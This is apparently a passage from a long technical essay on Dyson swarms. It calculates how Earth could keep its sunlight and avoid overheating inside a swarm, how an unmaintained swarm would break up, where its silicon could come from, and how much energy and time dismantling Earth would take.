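A long, narrow orbit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose both crossings happen farther out than Earth, where the collector can't block the Sun. If the two crossings are at distances r₁ and r₂, then

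1/r₁ + 1/r₂ = 2/p

where p is a length that sets the size of the orbit. If both distances are more than 1 AU, so is p. The closest approach to the Sun is p/(1 + e), where e measures how stretched the orbit is and is always less than 1. The collector therefore never comes within 0.5 AU of the Sun, and Mercury's average distance is 0.39.

Orbiting collectors can instead turn edge-on as they pass through the moving gap. At 48 kilometres per second, a typical crossing takes just under four hours. Since the gap covers one part in 73,000 of the sphere, a collector on an arbitrary orbit crosses it only about once every 32 years. A thin sheet that turns edge-on this rarely loses almost no collecting time, though in a swarm of billions some collectors would be edge-on at every moment.

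Instead of turning the collectors, the builder could keep the gap clear by timing their orbits. If every collector took exactly a quarter of a year to orbit the Sun, it would repeat the same positions relative to Earth each year, and the builder could leave empty every place in the swarm that would pass through the gap. But each of these places is in the gap for only four hours a year, so the builder would have to give up about 3 percent of all collectors.

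Very light mirrors can be placed more freely because sunlight helps support their weight. Statites do not orbit, so the builder could leave none of them near Earth's orbital plane. McInnes also describes orbits that sunlight holds above or below the Sun, stacked in parallel planes. This arrangement is meant to reduce collisions, but it would also allow an empty band around Earth's orbital plane. Near the Sun's poles, sunlight has to support almost all of a mirror's weight, so a complete swarm of this kind needs mirrors nearly as light as statites.

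Even these mirrors don't require leaving a whole band empty. If a mirror at Mercury's distance has an areal density of 1.6 grams per square metre, the pressure of sunlight cancels 94 percent of the Sun's gravity on it. The remaining 6 percent is just enough to keep the mirror circling the Sun once a year. A layer of such mirrors would keep pace with Earth, so the gap could stay in one place within the layer and no mirror would have to turn aside.

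### A gap lets in light but does not keep out heat

Opening a gap in a finished swarm would restore Earth's full sunlight of 1,360 watts per square metre, but Earth would also receive 1,360 watts per square metre of infrared from the rest of the swarm. With the same assumptions as before, it would absorb an average of 238 + 306 = 544 watts per square metre, which would raise its radiating temperature to 40 °C. The absorbed power is nearly twice what a wet atmosphere can radiate, so the oceans would probably boil if the builder did nothing else.

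It could prevent this by aiming the heat away from Earth. Only 31 percent of the sphere is in view from Earth at any moment. If the collectors there shed their heat from flat panels, and kept those panels edge-on to Earth to within a few degrees, very little heat would reach Earth. This would require extra panels and constant aiming, but no power would be lost.

A shade near Earth could also block the infrared. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, designed one to protect Earth when the Sun grows into a red giant billions of years from now. The shade would have a radius of 350,000 kilometres and sit 500,000 kilometres from Earth, just beyond the Moon. It would hide 70 degrees of the sky, enough to cover a swarm 45 degrees wide, but it would also cover the gap, so Earth would need another source of light.

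### Lighting Earth with lamps

Harry's plan replaces all 173,000 terawatts of Earth's sunlight with light from an array of lasers tuned to the Sun's colours, minus the most harmful ultraviolet. Fusion reactors floating in the atmospheres of the giant planets power the lasers, because the system has to outlast the Sun. The beam reaches Earth through a relay that shares Earth's orbit, 60 degrees ahead or behind. Since the relay stays in the same position relative to Earth and the Sun, Earth keeps its days, nights and seasons.

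A builder with a Dyson swarm would already have enough power to replace Earth's sunlight with lamps. If collectors turned a third of their sunlight into electricity and lamps turned half of that into light, this would take 2.7 × 10^-9 of the Sun's output. That is about 5,000 times less than a plain gap in the swarm would let through, because lamps can aim all their light at Earth.

The lamps would be much larger than Harry suggests. Harry gives the laser array a diameter of 15 kilometres, so it would emit about a gigawatt per square metre, and considers this achievable because modern lasers reach such intensities. But if the lasers wasted as much power as they emitted, they would also have to shed a gigawatt of heat per square metre. The array would have to be at 11,500 K to radiate that heat from its own face. At 1,000 K, it would need about 3 million square kilometres of radiating surface,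 equal to a disc 2,000 kilometres across.

The builder could reduce Earth's heat load by supplying only visible light, which carries about 40 percent of the energy in sunlight. Plants would still grow, and Earth could receive a little under half of the swarm's infrared without absorbing more total heat than it does today.

The table compares the ways of keeping Earth lit. None of the figures includes the cost of keeping the swarm's heat away.

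| Method | Light or collectors given up | Suitable swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 0.0000003% | any |
| Gap that follows Earth | 0.0014% | collectors that turn edge-on, or very light mirrors that circle once a year |
| Permanently empty band | 0.74% | very light mirrors only |
| Orbits timed to miss the gap | 3% | orbiting collectors with a period of exactly a quarter of a year |

All of these are small shares of the Sun's output. Lamps use the least power but make Earth dependent on a machine. Harry warns that the biosphere would die within hours if the shade failed, but that shade would be shielding Earth from a red giant. Under today's Sun, the danger would be that the lamps failed, leaving Earth dark until someone repaired them.

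### If nobody maintains the swarm

A gap that depends on turning collectors edge-on could close within five hours if all of them stopped turning, because a collector at Mercury's distance takes that long to cross the gap. The gap would fill with collectors facing the Sun before many had collided. Orbits timed to miss the gap would keep it open longer, but speed errors of about a metre per second would blur it over roughly 20 years.

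Collisions would then destroy the swarm. By the formulas in *Ground to Dust*, once the orbits had become random, a collector in a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would hit another after about two weeks on average, but the swarm would break up in about six hours. At 48 kilometres per second, each kilogram of debris carries enough energy to shatter more than 11,000 kilograms of satellite. The first collisions produce mostly fine fragments, which dig craters in other collectors and throw out larger pieces. Those pieces can destroy whole collectors, so the number of dangerous fragments rises far faster than it would from collisions between intact collectors alone.

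Orderly orbits only postpone this. The best arrangement in *Ground to Dust* is a set of circular belts at slightly different distances from the Sun, with each belt tilted a little more than the last. Neighbouring collectors then move in almost the same direction, so the first collisions are gentle. But these still knock collectors into other belts, where collisions are faster. *Dust to Dust* adds that once belts overlap, the ordering does not lengthen the time between collisions, because packing collectors into belts crowds them together.

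The planets' gravity would eventually push the belts into one another. At Mercury's distance, the formulas give about 600,000 years for Jupiter's pull to change the orbits substantially, and about the same for Venus's pull. A swarm so crowded that its belts already cross would not last nearly that long, because its collectors must pass through gaps between others at exactly the right moments.

Upkeep is not especially hard for an active builder. Sunlight alone could change the speed of a collector with a mass of 3.92 kilograms per square metre by up to about 240 metres per second each year, far more than is needed to cancel the pull of the planets.

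*Ground to Dust* also suggests that builders might dismantle or eject planets that disturb their swarms. Such disturbance is a weak reason to remove Earth, because Earth's gravity would disturb a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun less than half as fast as Jupiter's or Venus's would, and steering can correct for all three.

As the Sun slowly brightens, its light would push harder on unattended statites and drive a thin cloud of them out of the solar system within about 100,000 years. McInnes finds that a dense cloud would swell instead and could survive. But if a mirror's angle or reflectivity changed, sunlight would no longer balance its weight, and no operator would be there to close or reopen a gap in the cloud.

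If an orbiting swarm starts breaking up, the debris could block more light than the collectors did. Breaking a solid plate into dust exposes the material inside it, so the same mass can block more light. If half-millimetre iron plates became grains two thousandths of a millimetre across, the grains would have enough area to cover the sphere hundreds of times over, and some would drift through any gap. A film a thousandth of a millimetre thick is about as thin as the dust, so its fragments would block no more light than the intact film.

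The dust would not stay for long. Sunlight pushes the finest grains out of the solar system in about one orbital period, which is 88 days for a swarm at Mercury's distance. This happens to iron grains less than about 0.3 thousandths of a millimetre across.

Some of that dust would hit Earth on its way out. If all of it left evenly in every direction, a swarm of 3.92 kilograms per square metre would deliver about 150 grams to each square metre of Earth's surface. That much fine dust suspended in the air would block sunlight until it settled, even after the swarm had gone. A swarm of bare film at 8 grams per square metre would deliver only 0.3 grams per square metre, enough to dim sunlight but not block it.

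## A swarm outside Earth's orbit and the heat it would return

Collectors outside Earth's orbit never pass between Earth and the Sun, so even a complete swarm there would not reduce daylight. It would still heat the planet, because sunlight warms the collectors and they can radiate some of that heat back inward. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculated this effect for a sphere made of solar panels. Ian Marius Peters, a solar cell researcher at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany, told pv magazine that the project began as curiosity and was partly a joke.

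### Why solar cells need a large sphere

A solar cell works because a particle of light with enough energy can free an electron in it. The minimum energy needed to do this is called the band gap. Peters found that a band gap of about 1.3 electronvolts, close to silicon's 1.1, suits a Dyson sphere best.

Heat makes freed electrons fall back sooner. The rate at which they fall back in the dark is roughly proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the band gap, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. For a gap of 1.3 electronvolts, going from 300 K to 400 K multiplies this rate by nearly 300,000. The cell's voltage depends only on the logarithm of the rate, so the cell becomes less efficient but still works. Peters puts the efficiency limit at 25 percent for a sphere at 1 AU and about 400 K, compared with roughly 30 percent at room temperature.

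The sphere gets that hot because it catches light over its whole inner face but loses heat to space only through an outer face of the same size, as *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* points out. Earth, by contrast, radiates heat from a larger area than the one that catches sunlight. A larger sphere would be cooler, but *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) shows that temperature falls only with the square root of the radius, so halving the temperature takes a sphere four times as wide, with sixteen times the area.

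Bare solar cells would run even hotter, because a surface radiates well only at wavelengths it absorbs well, and a semiconductor absorbs little of the infrared that warm objects give off. Peters therefore puts a black layer on the outside of the sphere to radiate the heat away.

### Heat from every side

If the sphere is closed and black on both faces, its outer face gives off 1,360 watts per square metre at 1 AU. The inner face is equally hot, so it gives off the same amount. The heat from the inner face crosses the sphere and strikes the other side, except for the part that hits Earth.

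Sunlight reaches Earth from one direction and averages a quarter of 1,360 watts over the whole surface. The sphere's heat comes from the entire sky, day and night, so every square metre of Earth gets the full amount. If Earth reflects 10 percent of it, as assumed earlier for the heat of an inner swarm, the balance for a sphere just outside Earth's orbit is

238 + 0.9 × 1,360 = 1,462 W/m²

T = (1,462 / 5.67 × 10^-8)^(1/4) ≈ 401 K

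This is 146 degrees above today's radiating temperature of 255 K. Peters's figure for a complete sphere is 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

| Radius of closed black sphere | Sphere's temperature | Heat reaching each m² of Earth | Earth's radiating temperature | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 393 K | 1,360 W | 401 K | 146 degrees |
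| 1.5 AU | 321 K | 604 W | 343 K | 88 degrees |
| 2.13 AU | 270 K | 300 W | 308 K | 53 degrees |
| 5.2 AU (Jupiter's distance) | 173 K | 50 W | 266 K | 11 degrees |
| 10 AU (just beyond Saturn) | 124 K | 14 W | 258 K | 3 degrees |

The 140-degree rise is therefore consistent with a closed sphere only slightly larger than Earth's orbit. At 2.13 AU, a distance Peters chose for a smaller project, the rise would be about 53 degrees. That would still be fatal, because Earth would absorb a total of 508 watts per square metre, probably enough to boil the oceans.

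### Gaps let the heat out

Coating the panels' inner faces to absorb sunlight but emit little infrared, as solar water heaters do, would not reduce the heat Earth receives inside a closed sphere, because a surface that emits little infrared also reflects most of the infrared that reaches it. Wright calculates that if the inner face reflects a share a of the heat each time, the heat crosses the sphere 1/(1 − a) times on average before the sphere absorbs it. A face that emits a tenth as much infrared as a black one at the same temperature reflects nine-tenths of what arrives, so its heat crosses ten times on average and Earth receives as much as it would with a black face.

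The coating helps only if the swarm has gaps through which the reflected heat can leave. Let f be the share of the sphere that panels cover, ε how well their inner face emits compared with a black surface, F the heat that each square metre of panel must get rid of, and B what its black outer face gives off. The infrared inside the swarm, q, comes from what the inner faces emit and what they reflect:

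q = f[εB + (1 − ε)q]

Each panel gains heat from the Sun and from the other panels, and loses it through both faces:

F + εq = B + εB

Eliminating B leaves

q = F × fε / (1 − f + ε)

With full coverage (f = 1), q equals F regardless of the coating. The next table gives the rise in Earth's radiating temperature for a swarm at 2.13 AU, where F is 300 watts if all the collected energy turns to heat at the panels.

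| Coverage | Black inner face | Inner face that emits a tenth as well |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.5 degrees | 1.8 degrees |
| 50% | 21 degrees | 6 degrees |
| 90% | 45 degrees | 28 degrees |
| 100% | 53 degrees | 53 degrees |

### Peters's compromise

As a compromise, Peters proposes a swarm covering 22 percent of a sphere at 2.13 AU, near the inner edge of the asteroid belt. It would turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity, or 15.6 × 10^24 watts, and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. The panels would have to be about 18 percent efficient (4 percent divided by 22 percent), which is ordinary for rooftop solar panels.

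By the formula above, a swarm with 22 percent coverage would warm Earth by less than 3 degrees only if its inner faces emitted less than about a fifth as much heat as a black surface. That limit rises to about a quarter if the electricity is used far from the swarm. This is consistent with Peters's choice of cells that emit poorly, with the black layer behind them. Black inner faces would nearly triple the warming.

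Press accounts of the study seem to contradict each other because they describe different designs. Universe Today's headline uses "uninhabitable" for the complete sphere, but the article also reports the compromise. pv magazine wrote that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life. This is true of the partial swarm, but not of a complete one at any distance Peters's cells would need. In the abstract, Peters says only that a sphere must extend beyond Earth's orbit for life to persist, and that Earth would then need a system to control its temperature.

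Other accounts place the swarm at different distances from the Sun. Project Dyson's *New Scientific Research Shapes Our Dyson Swarm Strategy* (2026) puts the swarm that causes 140 degrees of warming inside Earth's orbit, where a complete swarm would block Earth's sunlight. In *Kardashev’s Curse?*, Shaikh places it near Earth's orbit and says it would vaporize the oceans, which matches the heat balance for a swarm at 1 AU.

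### Three degrees may turn into nine

Conservation of energy determines how much heat arrives, but a planet's response also depends on clouds, ice and water vapour. Peters's claim to pv magazine that conservation of energy settles all the relevant questions therefore goes too far. In the simple balance, a rise of 3 degrees takes about 11 watts of extra absorbed heat per square metre. If each watt warmed the planet as much as a watt of heating from extra carbon dioxide, the eventual rise would be nearly 9 degrees. That is a rough guess, because infrared from the sky heats the air and ground differently from carbon dioxide, but it is still close to the 11 or 12 degrees that could make the heat deadly.

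Some of the swarm's heat would reach the ground directly, because the atmosphere is transparent between 8 and 12 microns, as Dyson noted. A surface at 270 K gives off about a quarter of its heat in that range.

Sunlight reflected by the panels would add to the warming. If they scattered a tenth of the light that hits them, each square metre of Earth would receive another 6.6 watts and absorb about 4.6, which is two-fifths of the extra heat allowed under the 3-degree limit. Nights would also be about as bright as a well-lit office.

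People on Earth could use almost none of the swarm's electricity. Using a billionth of it on the ground would release 31 watts of heat per square metre, and about half that would warm the planet by 12 degrees.

Anyone who had already built the partial swarm could cool Earth with little extra effort. Cancelling 11 watts per square metre means blocking about 5 percent of Earth's sunlight, which would reduce the light reaching crops by the same share. This would take a little over 6 million square kilometres of shade between Earth and the Sun, and the swarm has some 46 billion times that area.

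A sunshade could not protect Earth from the heat of a complete black sphere at 2.13 AU. Even with all sunlight blocked, Earth would absorb 270 watts per square metre from the sphere, more than the 238 it absorbs from the Sun today. The builder would have to surround the planet with a shield or open gaps in the swarm.

### Where the silicon would come from

Peters's design needs 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon. Its panels have an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres, so each square metre gets

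1.3 × 10^23 / 2.8 × 10^23 ≈ 0.46 kg

or a layer a fifth of a millimetre thick, about the thickness of an ordinary silicon wafer.

Mercury may not have enough silicon for the swarm, even though the total is only 39 percent of the planet's mass. If only 30 percent of Mercury is rock, as Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, all its rock weighs less than the silicon the swarm needs. The table assumes that rock is 21 percent silicon by mass and leaves out any silicon in the metal cores.

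| Source | Silicon in its rock (kg) | Share of what the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 5 × 10^20 | 0.4% |
| Moon | 1.5 × 10^22 | 12% |
| Mercury | 2.1 × 10^22 | 16% |
| Mars | 1.0 × 10^23 | 78% |
| Venus | 7.2 × 10^23 | 550% |
| Earth | 8.4 × 10^23 | 650% |

Even if a tenth of Mercury's metal were also silicon, the planet could supply only about a third of the silicon needed. Mars, Mercury, the Moon and the asteroid belt together would supply barely enough, with no margin for error in these estimates.

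Peters is right that the solar system has enough silicon, but among the rocky planets only Venus and Earth have plenty. Using Venus would mean removing nearly a fifth of its rock. Lifting that rock and carrying its silicon out to 2.13 AU would take at least 8 × 10^31 joules, about two months of the finished swarm's output.

Cells a tenth as thick would need only 1.3 × 10^22 kilograms of silicon, which the rock of either Mercury or the Moon could supply. Such cells work, though they miss some of the light because silicon absorbs it weakly.

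### Why a builder might stay closer to the Sun

The panels in Peters's compromise design have almost exactly the area of a complete sphere at 1 AU, so at that distance they could catch all of the Sun's light. Sunlight there is 4.5 times as strong as where the design places them. At Peters's efficiency limit, the panels would turn 25 percent of the Sun's output into electricity, six times as much as in the compromise design, and Earth would be about 140 degrees hotter.

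Builders who used heat engines would have even less reason to build far from the Sun. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) concludes that extra mass brings extremely little return once a small sphere is complete, which favours hot, compact spheres. The fraction of sunlight that can be turned into work is at most 1 − T/5,772, where T is the sphere's temperature in kelvins and 5,772 K is the temperature of the Sun's surface. This limit is 89 percent for a sphere at Mercury's distance and 95 percent for one at 2.13 AU, which has 30 times the area.

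Peters's compromise is therefore a wasteful way to keep Earth habitable, since it leaves 96 percent of the Sun's output unused. An inner swarm with a gap that follows Earth would lose 0.0014 percent of its light, though it would also have to aim its heat away from Earth. An outer swarm could also cover more than 22 percent of the sphere. If its inner faces emitted a twentieth as much heat as a black surface, it could cover 48 percent before the simple balance gave 3 degrees of warming.

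## Taking Earth apart

A Dyson swarm can be built without Earth's matter. A thin iron film around the Sun at Mercury's distance would use about a thousandth of Mercury, and even the heavy collectors of the 31-year plan would leave every planet except Mercury whole. The rocky bodies of the inner solar system other than Earth hold 5.9 × 10^24 kilograms, enough for 140 kilograms on every square metre of a complete swarm at Mercury's distance. A builder would dismantle Earth only if it wanted matter for something besides collectors, or if its factories were already on Earth and moving them seemed harder than using the planet's matter.

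### Uses for a planet's worth of matter

The table gives what each use could get out of the whole planet.

| Use | What Earth would provide |
|---|---|
| Computers as heavy as SpaceX's first orbital data centres | six complete swarms at Earth's distance from the Sun |
| Data storage as dense as DNA | 5 × 10^48 bits |
| Radiators of 100 grams per square metre | enough to cool a complete swarm to 103 K |
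| Shielded living space | 1.1 million times Earth's surface |
| Fusion fuel from the deuterium in the oceans | half a day of solar output |
| Mass converted entirely into energy | 45 million years of solar output |

A builder making computers would use all the Sun's light before it used up the planets. Suppose it turned 89 percent of that light into electricity, about five times the efficiency of SpaceX's panels. At SpaceX's 70 watts per kilogram, it would need 4.9 × 10^24 kilograms of computers, which is about the mass of Venus. Computers that used more power per kilogram would require less mass.

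Memory has no such limit, because stored data needs hardly any power. A builder that wanted to store as much data as possible could therefore always use the matter of another planet. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could store 5 × 10^22 bits, about 20 times the estimate they cite for all the data in the human world. DNA stores about a fiftieth as much per gram.

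Radiators could also use up a planet's worth of material. The least energy a computer needs to erase one bit is proportional to its temperature, so a colder swarm can do more computing with the same sunlight. But halving the temperature requires 16 times the radiating area. A complete swarm at Earth's distance runs at 393 K. Radiating the same power at 100 K takes 6.7 × 10^25 square metres, the area of a sphere reaching well beyond Saturn's orbit. At 100 grams per square metre, the radiators would weigh slightly more than Earth, and the swarm could do up to four times as much computing.

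Living space needs the most matter of all. On Earth, about ten tonnes of air above every square metre of ground protect people from cosmic rays. If space habitats had equally heavy shielding, Earth's mass could shield an area 1.1 million times Earth's surface. Shielding enough habitats to use all the Sun's light, at the strength Earth receives averaged over day and night, would take 1,900 times Earth's mass. A builder that wants living space would therefore run short of matter long before light, although hydrogen from the giant planets could provide much of the shielding.

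In *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023), Narasimha, Safonova and Sivaram propose moving planets into habitable orbits instead of dismantling them. They calculate that pushing Mars 0.3 AU closer to the Sun with lasers would take about 10^32 joules. That is 20 times the energy needed to pull Mars apart, and the builder would gain the surface of one small planet. Used as shielding for habitats, Mars's mass would cover 125,000 times Earth's surface. Their proposal suits a builder that values intact planets, but it doesn't save energy or matter.

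Earth's nuclear fuel is worth much less than its rock. The oceans contain about 4.6 × 10^16 kilograms of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses far more easily than the ordinary kind. Fusing all of it would release 1.6 × 10^31 joules, and the uranium and thorium in the continents hold a similar amount. That much energy would be very valuable before a swarm exists, since it could run today's world for 25 billion years or lift all of Mercury nine times over, but a complete swarm would collect it in half a day. Jupiter also has over a million times as much deuterium as the oceans. Its ordinary hydrogen could release about 10^42 joules, which Narasimha and colleagues describe as more than 100 million years of solar output, though 80 million is closer.

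Converting Earth's entire mass into energy, the last row of the table, would release by far the most energy, about 1 percent of what the Sun will radiate over the next five billion years, but nobody knows how to do it. Gas spiralling into a fast-spinning black hole can release up to about 40 percent of its mass as energy, but the builder would first need a suitable black hole.

### Half of one stock and almost none of another

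Whether Earth is worth taking depends on what else the builder can reach. Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* estimates the usable matter in the solar system, which it takes to be nearly everything heavier than helium. The inner planets, the Moon and the asteroids contain 1.2 × 10^25 kilograms of it. The outer planets add about 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms, mostly as rock and ice deep inside. The Sun holds far more, because elements heavier than helium make up about 1.4 percent of its mass.

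| Stock | Total | Earth's share |
|---|---|---|
| Rock and metal of the inner solar system | 1.2 × 10^25 kg | 50% |
| The same, with the outer planets' rock and ice | 1.8 × 10^26 kg | 3% |
| Elements heavier than helium, with the Sun's | 2.8 × 10^28 kg | 0.02% |
| All mass | 2.0 × 10^30 kg | 0.0003% |
| Sunlight | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 0.00000005% |

The second row is the least certain. Narasimha and colleagues give the same total, but they also estimate that 13 percent of Jupiter's mass is usable. That would be 2.5 × 10^26 kilograms from Jupiter alone, more than their total for the whole solar system. If the 13 percent figure is right, Earth's share falls below 2 percent.

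How much a builder would gain by adding Earth can be worked out for radiators. Suppose it puts all the matter it has into them. The temperature falls with the fourth root of their area, so the computing it can do, C, grows with only the fourth root of their mass, M:

C ∝ M^(1/4)

If the builder has the rest of the inner solar system, adding Earth doubles M and raises C by 19 percent. If the builder also has the outer planets' rock and ice, adding Earth raises C by 0.8 percent. If it has the Sun's heavy elements as well, the increase is 0.005 percent.

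For memory or living space, which grow in proportion to mass, the gains would be 100 percent, 3 percent and 0.02 percent. A builder that wants as much matter as possible therefore has the strongest reason to take Earth after using up the smaller rocky bodies and before it can mine the giant planets. That period might be short, because pulling Uranus apart takes 1.2 × 10^34 joules, about a year of the Sun's full output, and would yield seven times as much usable material as Earth.

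### Earth's place in the queue

If the builder chose the order by lifting energy alone, it would follow the order of the next table. For the giant planets, the energy includes removing the hydrogen and helium that surround the useful material, and the amounts of material are Sandberg's rough estimates.

| Body | Energy per usable kg (MJ) | Running total of usable material (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | under 0.1 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
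| Moon | 1.7 | 7.6 × 10^22 |
| Mercury | 5.4 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| Mars | 7.6 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Venus | 32 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Earth | 38 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Uranus | 280 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Neptune | 340 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Saturn | 13,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Jupiter | 36,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

Earth would be the last rocky planet to be taken apart. A project that needed less than 5.9 × 10^24 kilograms would not reach it. If a project needed more, taking matter from Earth would require one-seventh as much energy as taking it from the next planet. Sandberg guesses that self-copying machines could turn the asteroid belt and small moons into habitats within a few years, and that larger planets would take 10 to 1,000 times as long.

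An indifferent builder could easily start on Earth before Venus. Moving a kilogram from Venus's orbit to Earth's takes two changes of speed of about 2.5 kilometres per second each, or roughly 7 megajoules. A builder that wants its material at Earth's distance from the Sun would therefore need almost the same energy per kilogram from either planet. Venus also has a surface hot enough to melt lead, while Earth would already have mines, power lines and factories.

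The large moons of the outer planets are an alternative source of material. Their own gravity is weak, but the material also has to escape the planet they orbit. Escaping both takes about 18 megajoules per kilogram from Saturn's moon Titan, which is less than from Venus, and about 60 from Jupiter's moon Ganymede. All of these moons together have about the mass of Mars, and much of that is ice.

Fusion would upset any order based on the energy needed to dismantle each planet. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, describes a proposal by J. H. Fremlin and Anthony Michaelis in which machines dip into Jupiter's atmosphere, scoop up hydrogen, fuse it into heavier elements and use the energy to carry the product away. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases enough energy to lift more than 500,000 kilograms out of Jupiter. A builder with such machines would have little reason to care whether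 a planet took 38 megajoules per kilogram to dismantle or 1,000. It could also make its own heavy elements, although Sandberg asks in his FAQ why anyone able to fuse matter on that scale would bother with a Dyson sphere. Elsewhere in the FAQ, he gives one answer, that the waste heat would still need radiators of about that size.

### Dyson's way of spinning a planet apart

Freeman Dyson described a method for dismantling planets in a 1966 essay, *The Search for Extraterrestrial Technology*. He set himself three rules, listed in *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (2014): to think of the largest activities that physics allows, to use only technology that people of 1965 could understand, and to ignore cost. According to Wright, Dyson also argued that light, rigid structures up to a million kilometres across are possible in space.

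Dyson's method turns the planet into the rotor of an electric motor. The builder lays metal cables along the lines of latitude and runs a weak current through them, which gives the planet a magnetic field. Generators in orbit produce an opposing field. As they pass, the two fields push on each other, so the generators lose some of their orbital motion and the planet spins a little faster. A steady stream of generators has to pass in the right positions.

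A planet starts to come apart when its equator moves at orbital speed. For a rigid sphere of radius R and mass M, that happens when one turn takes

T = 2π √(R³ / GM)

For Earth, this gives a rotation period of 84 minutes. A real planet bulges as it spins faster, and Freitas gives Dyson's figure for an Earth-sized planet as about 100 minutes, at which point "the equator is just ready to take off into space". Further spinning keeps peeling material off.

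Freitas estimates that spinning Earth this fast would take 4 × 10^30 joules, which looks ten times too low. Earth's present spin holds about 2 × 10^29 joules, according to Scientific American. Spin energy grows with the square of the rate, so going from one turn in 1,436 minutes to one in 100 multiplies it by about 200, to 4 × 10^31 joules. Even that is less than a fifth of the energy needed to take Earth apart. Rock that leaves the equator at orbital speed has only half the energy it needs to escape, so it collects in a disc around the planet until something lifts it farther.

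Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever Happened to Dyson Spheres* puts the time needed to dismantle a planet like Jupiter at tens of thousands of years. Taking Earth apart in 30,000 years would require an average of 2.6 × 10^20 watts. That is 1,500 times the sunlight Earth receives, but less than a millionth of the Sun's output.

People would be in danger long before the 30,000 years were up. At that average power, the day would shrink to 12 hours within about 75 years. Seawater would respond to the faster spin immediately, but the rock beneath it would take thousands of years to adjust, so the oceans would drain from the poles and cover the tropics with kilometres of water. The cables would also have to be extremely efficient, because if more than about 0.003 percent of the power turned into heat at the surface, the planet would warm by over 12 degrees.

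Dyson never recommended any of this. In *The Dyson sphere*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1998, he said he was only pointing out what aliens might have done to get material, and that this idea, too, came from Stapledon.

It may now be possible to search for signs that anyone has dismantled a planet. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026) propose in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* to search a cubic metre of lunar soil for tiny manufactured grains, which large orbiting structures would shed as they broke up. If there were none, they calculate, Sun-like stars could not typically have scattered more than about a tenth of an Earth mass of durable artificial dust over the galaxy's history. That would be evidence against widespread, badly maintained swarms, but little evidence against builders that dismantle planets and keep the material.

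### The surface overheats first

The heat limit that slows the dismantling of Mercury is about 20 times more severe on Earth, because lifting Earth's matter away takes that much more energy per square metre of surface. If the machines release one joule of heat at the surface for every joule of lifting, instead of the nine in the Mercury plan, the shortest possible time is Earth's binding energy (2.5 × 10^32 joules) divided by the rate at which the surface can shed extra heat. The first three limits in the table apply to industry on Earth. The last column gives the depth of rock that the builder could remove in its first hundred years, averaged over land and sea floor.

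| State of the surface | Extra heat (W) | Time to remove Earth | Rock removed in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 degrees warmer | 1.7 × 10^15 | 4.7 billion years | 6 cm |
| 12 degrees warmer | 8 × 10^15 | 1 billion years | 30 cm |
| Oceans start to evaporate away | 2.1 × 10^16 | 380 million years | 80 cm |
| 100 °C, no water vapour | 4 × 10^17 | 20 million years | 15 m |
| 1,000 K | 2.9 × 10^19 | 270,000 years | 1.1 km |
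| 2,000 K (rock melts) | 4.6 × 10^20 | 17,000 years | 17 km |

Dismantling Earth slowly enough to keep the climate tolerable would take billions of years, by which time the brightening Sun would have made Earth uninhabitable anyway. With machines that are 95 percent efficient, every time in the table would be 19 times shorter, but dismantling Earth within the 12-degree limit would still take at least 50 million years. To finish in a thousand years under that limit, the builder could let only a millionth of the energy become heat on the ground.

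The heat would become deadly when the builder had removed only a tiny fraction of Earth's mass. Suppose a launching industry doubles every year and uses all its power for lifting, with an equal amount of waste heat. By the time the heat reaches the deadly level of 8 × 10^15 watts, the industry will have launched about 6 × 10^15 kilograms. That is a billionth of Earth's mass, or a layer of rock 4 millimetres thick. A shorter doubling time would make the layer thinner.

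Even a method that released no heat would leave people nowhere to live. Earth's crust is only about half a percent of the planet's mass, and it is about seven kilometres thick beneath the oceans. Removing it would expose rock at more than 1,000 °C across the whole planet.

Earth's internal heat is a smaller problem for the builder than the heat from the builder's machines. The interior holds about 10^31 joules, which a surface at 1,000 K could radiate away in about 11,000 years. This adds little to the 270,000 years needed to radiate the machines' heat.

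The short times people quote for taking Earth apart don't take all of this into account. Orion's Arm's *Planetary Resource Extraction and Disassembly*, an article for a shared science-fiction setting, gives a time of 22 days. If the waste heat equalled the energy used to lift the material, the surface would have to be at about 45,000 K to finish that fast. The article does include a way to handle heat, with shells around the planet that radiate it away and catch vapour, and it compares the last stage to a miniature star. Such shells might allow much shorter times than those in the table, but nobody has designed them.

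Heat matters much less to a builder that wants only a little of Earth. A complete iron film at Mercury's distance would require a layer of Earth about 250 metres deep. At 1,000 K, machines could lift it in 23 years. Mercury would be a better source, but a builder whose factories were all on Earth might not wait to move them.

### Would a builder in a hurry need Earth?

A builder might want Earth's matter to avoid delay. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything launched from here. Each probe that Armstrong and Sandberg would send to other galaxies carries a replicator, a machine that can copy itself on arrival, and most designs also carry a rocket to slow down.

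| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

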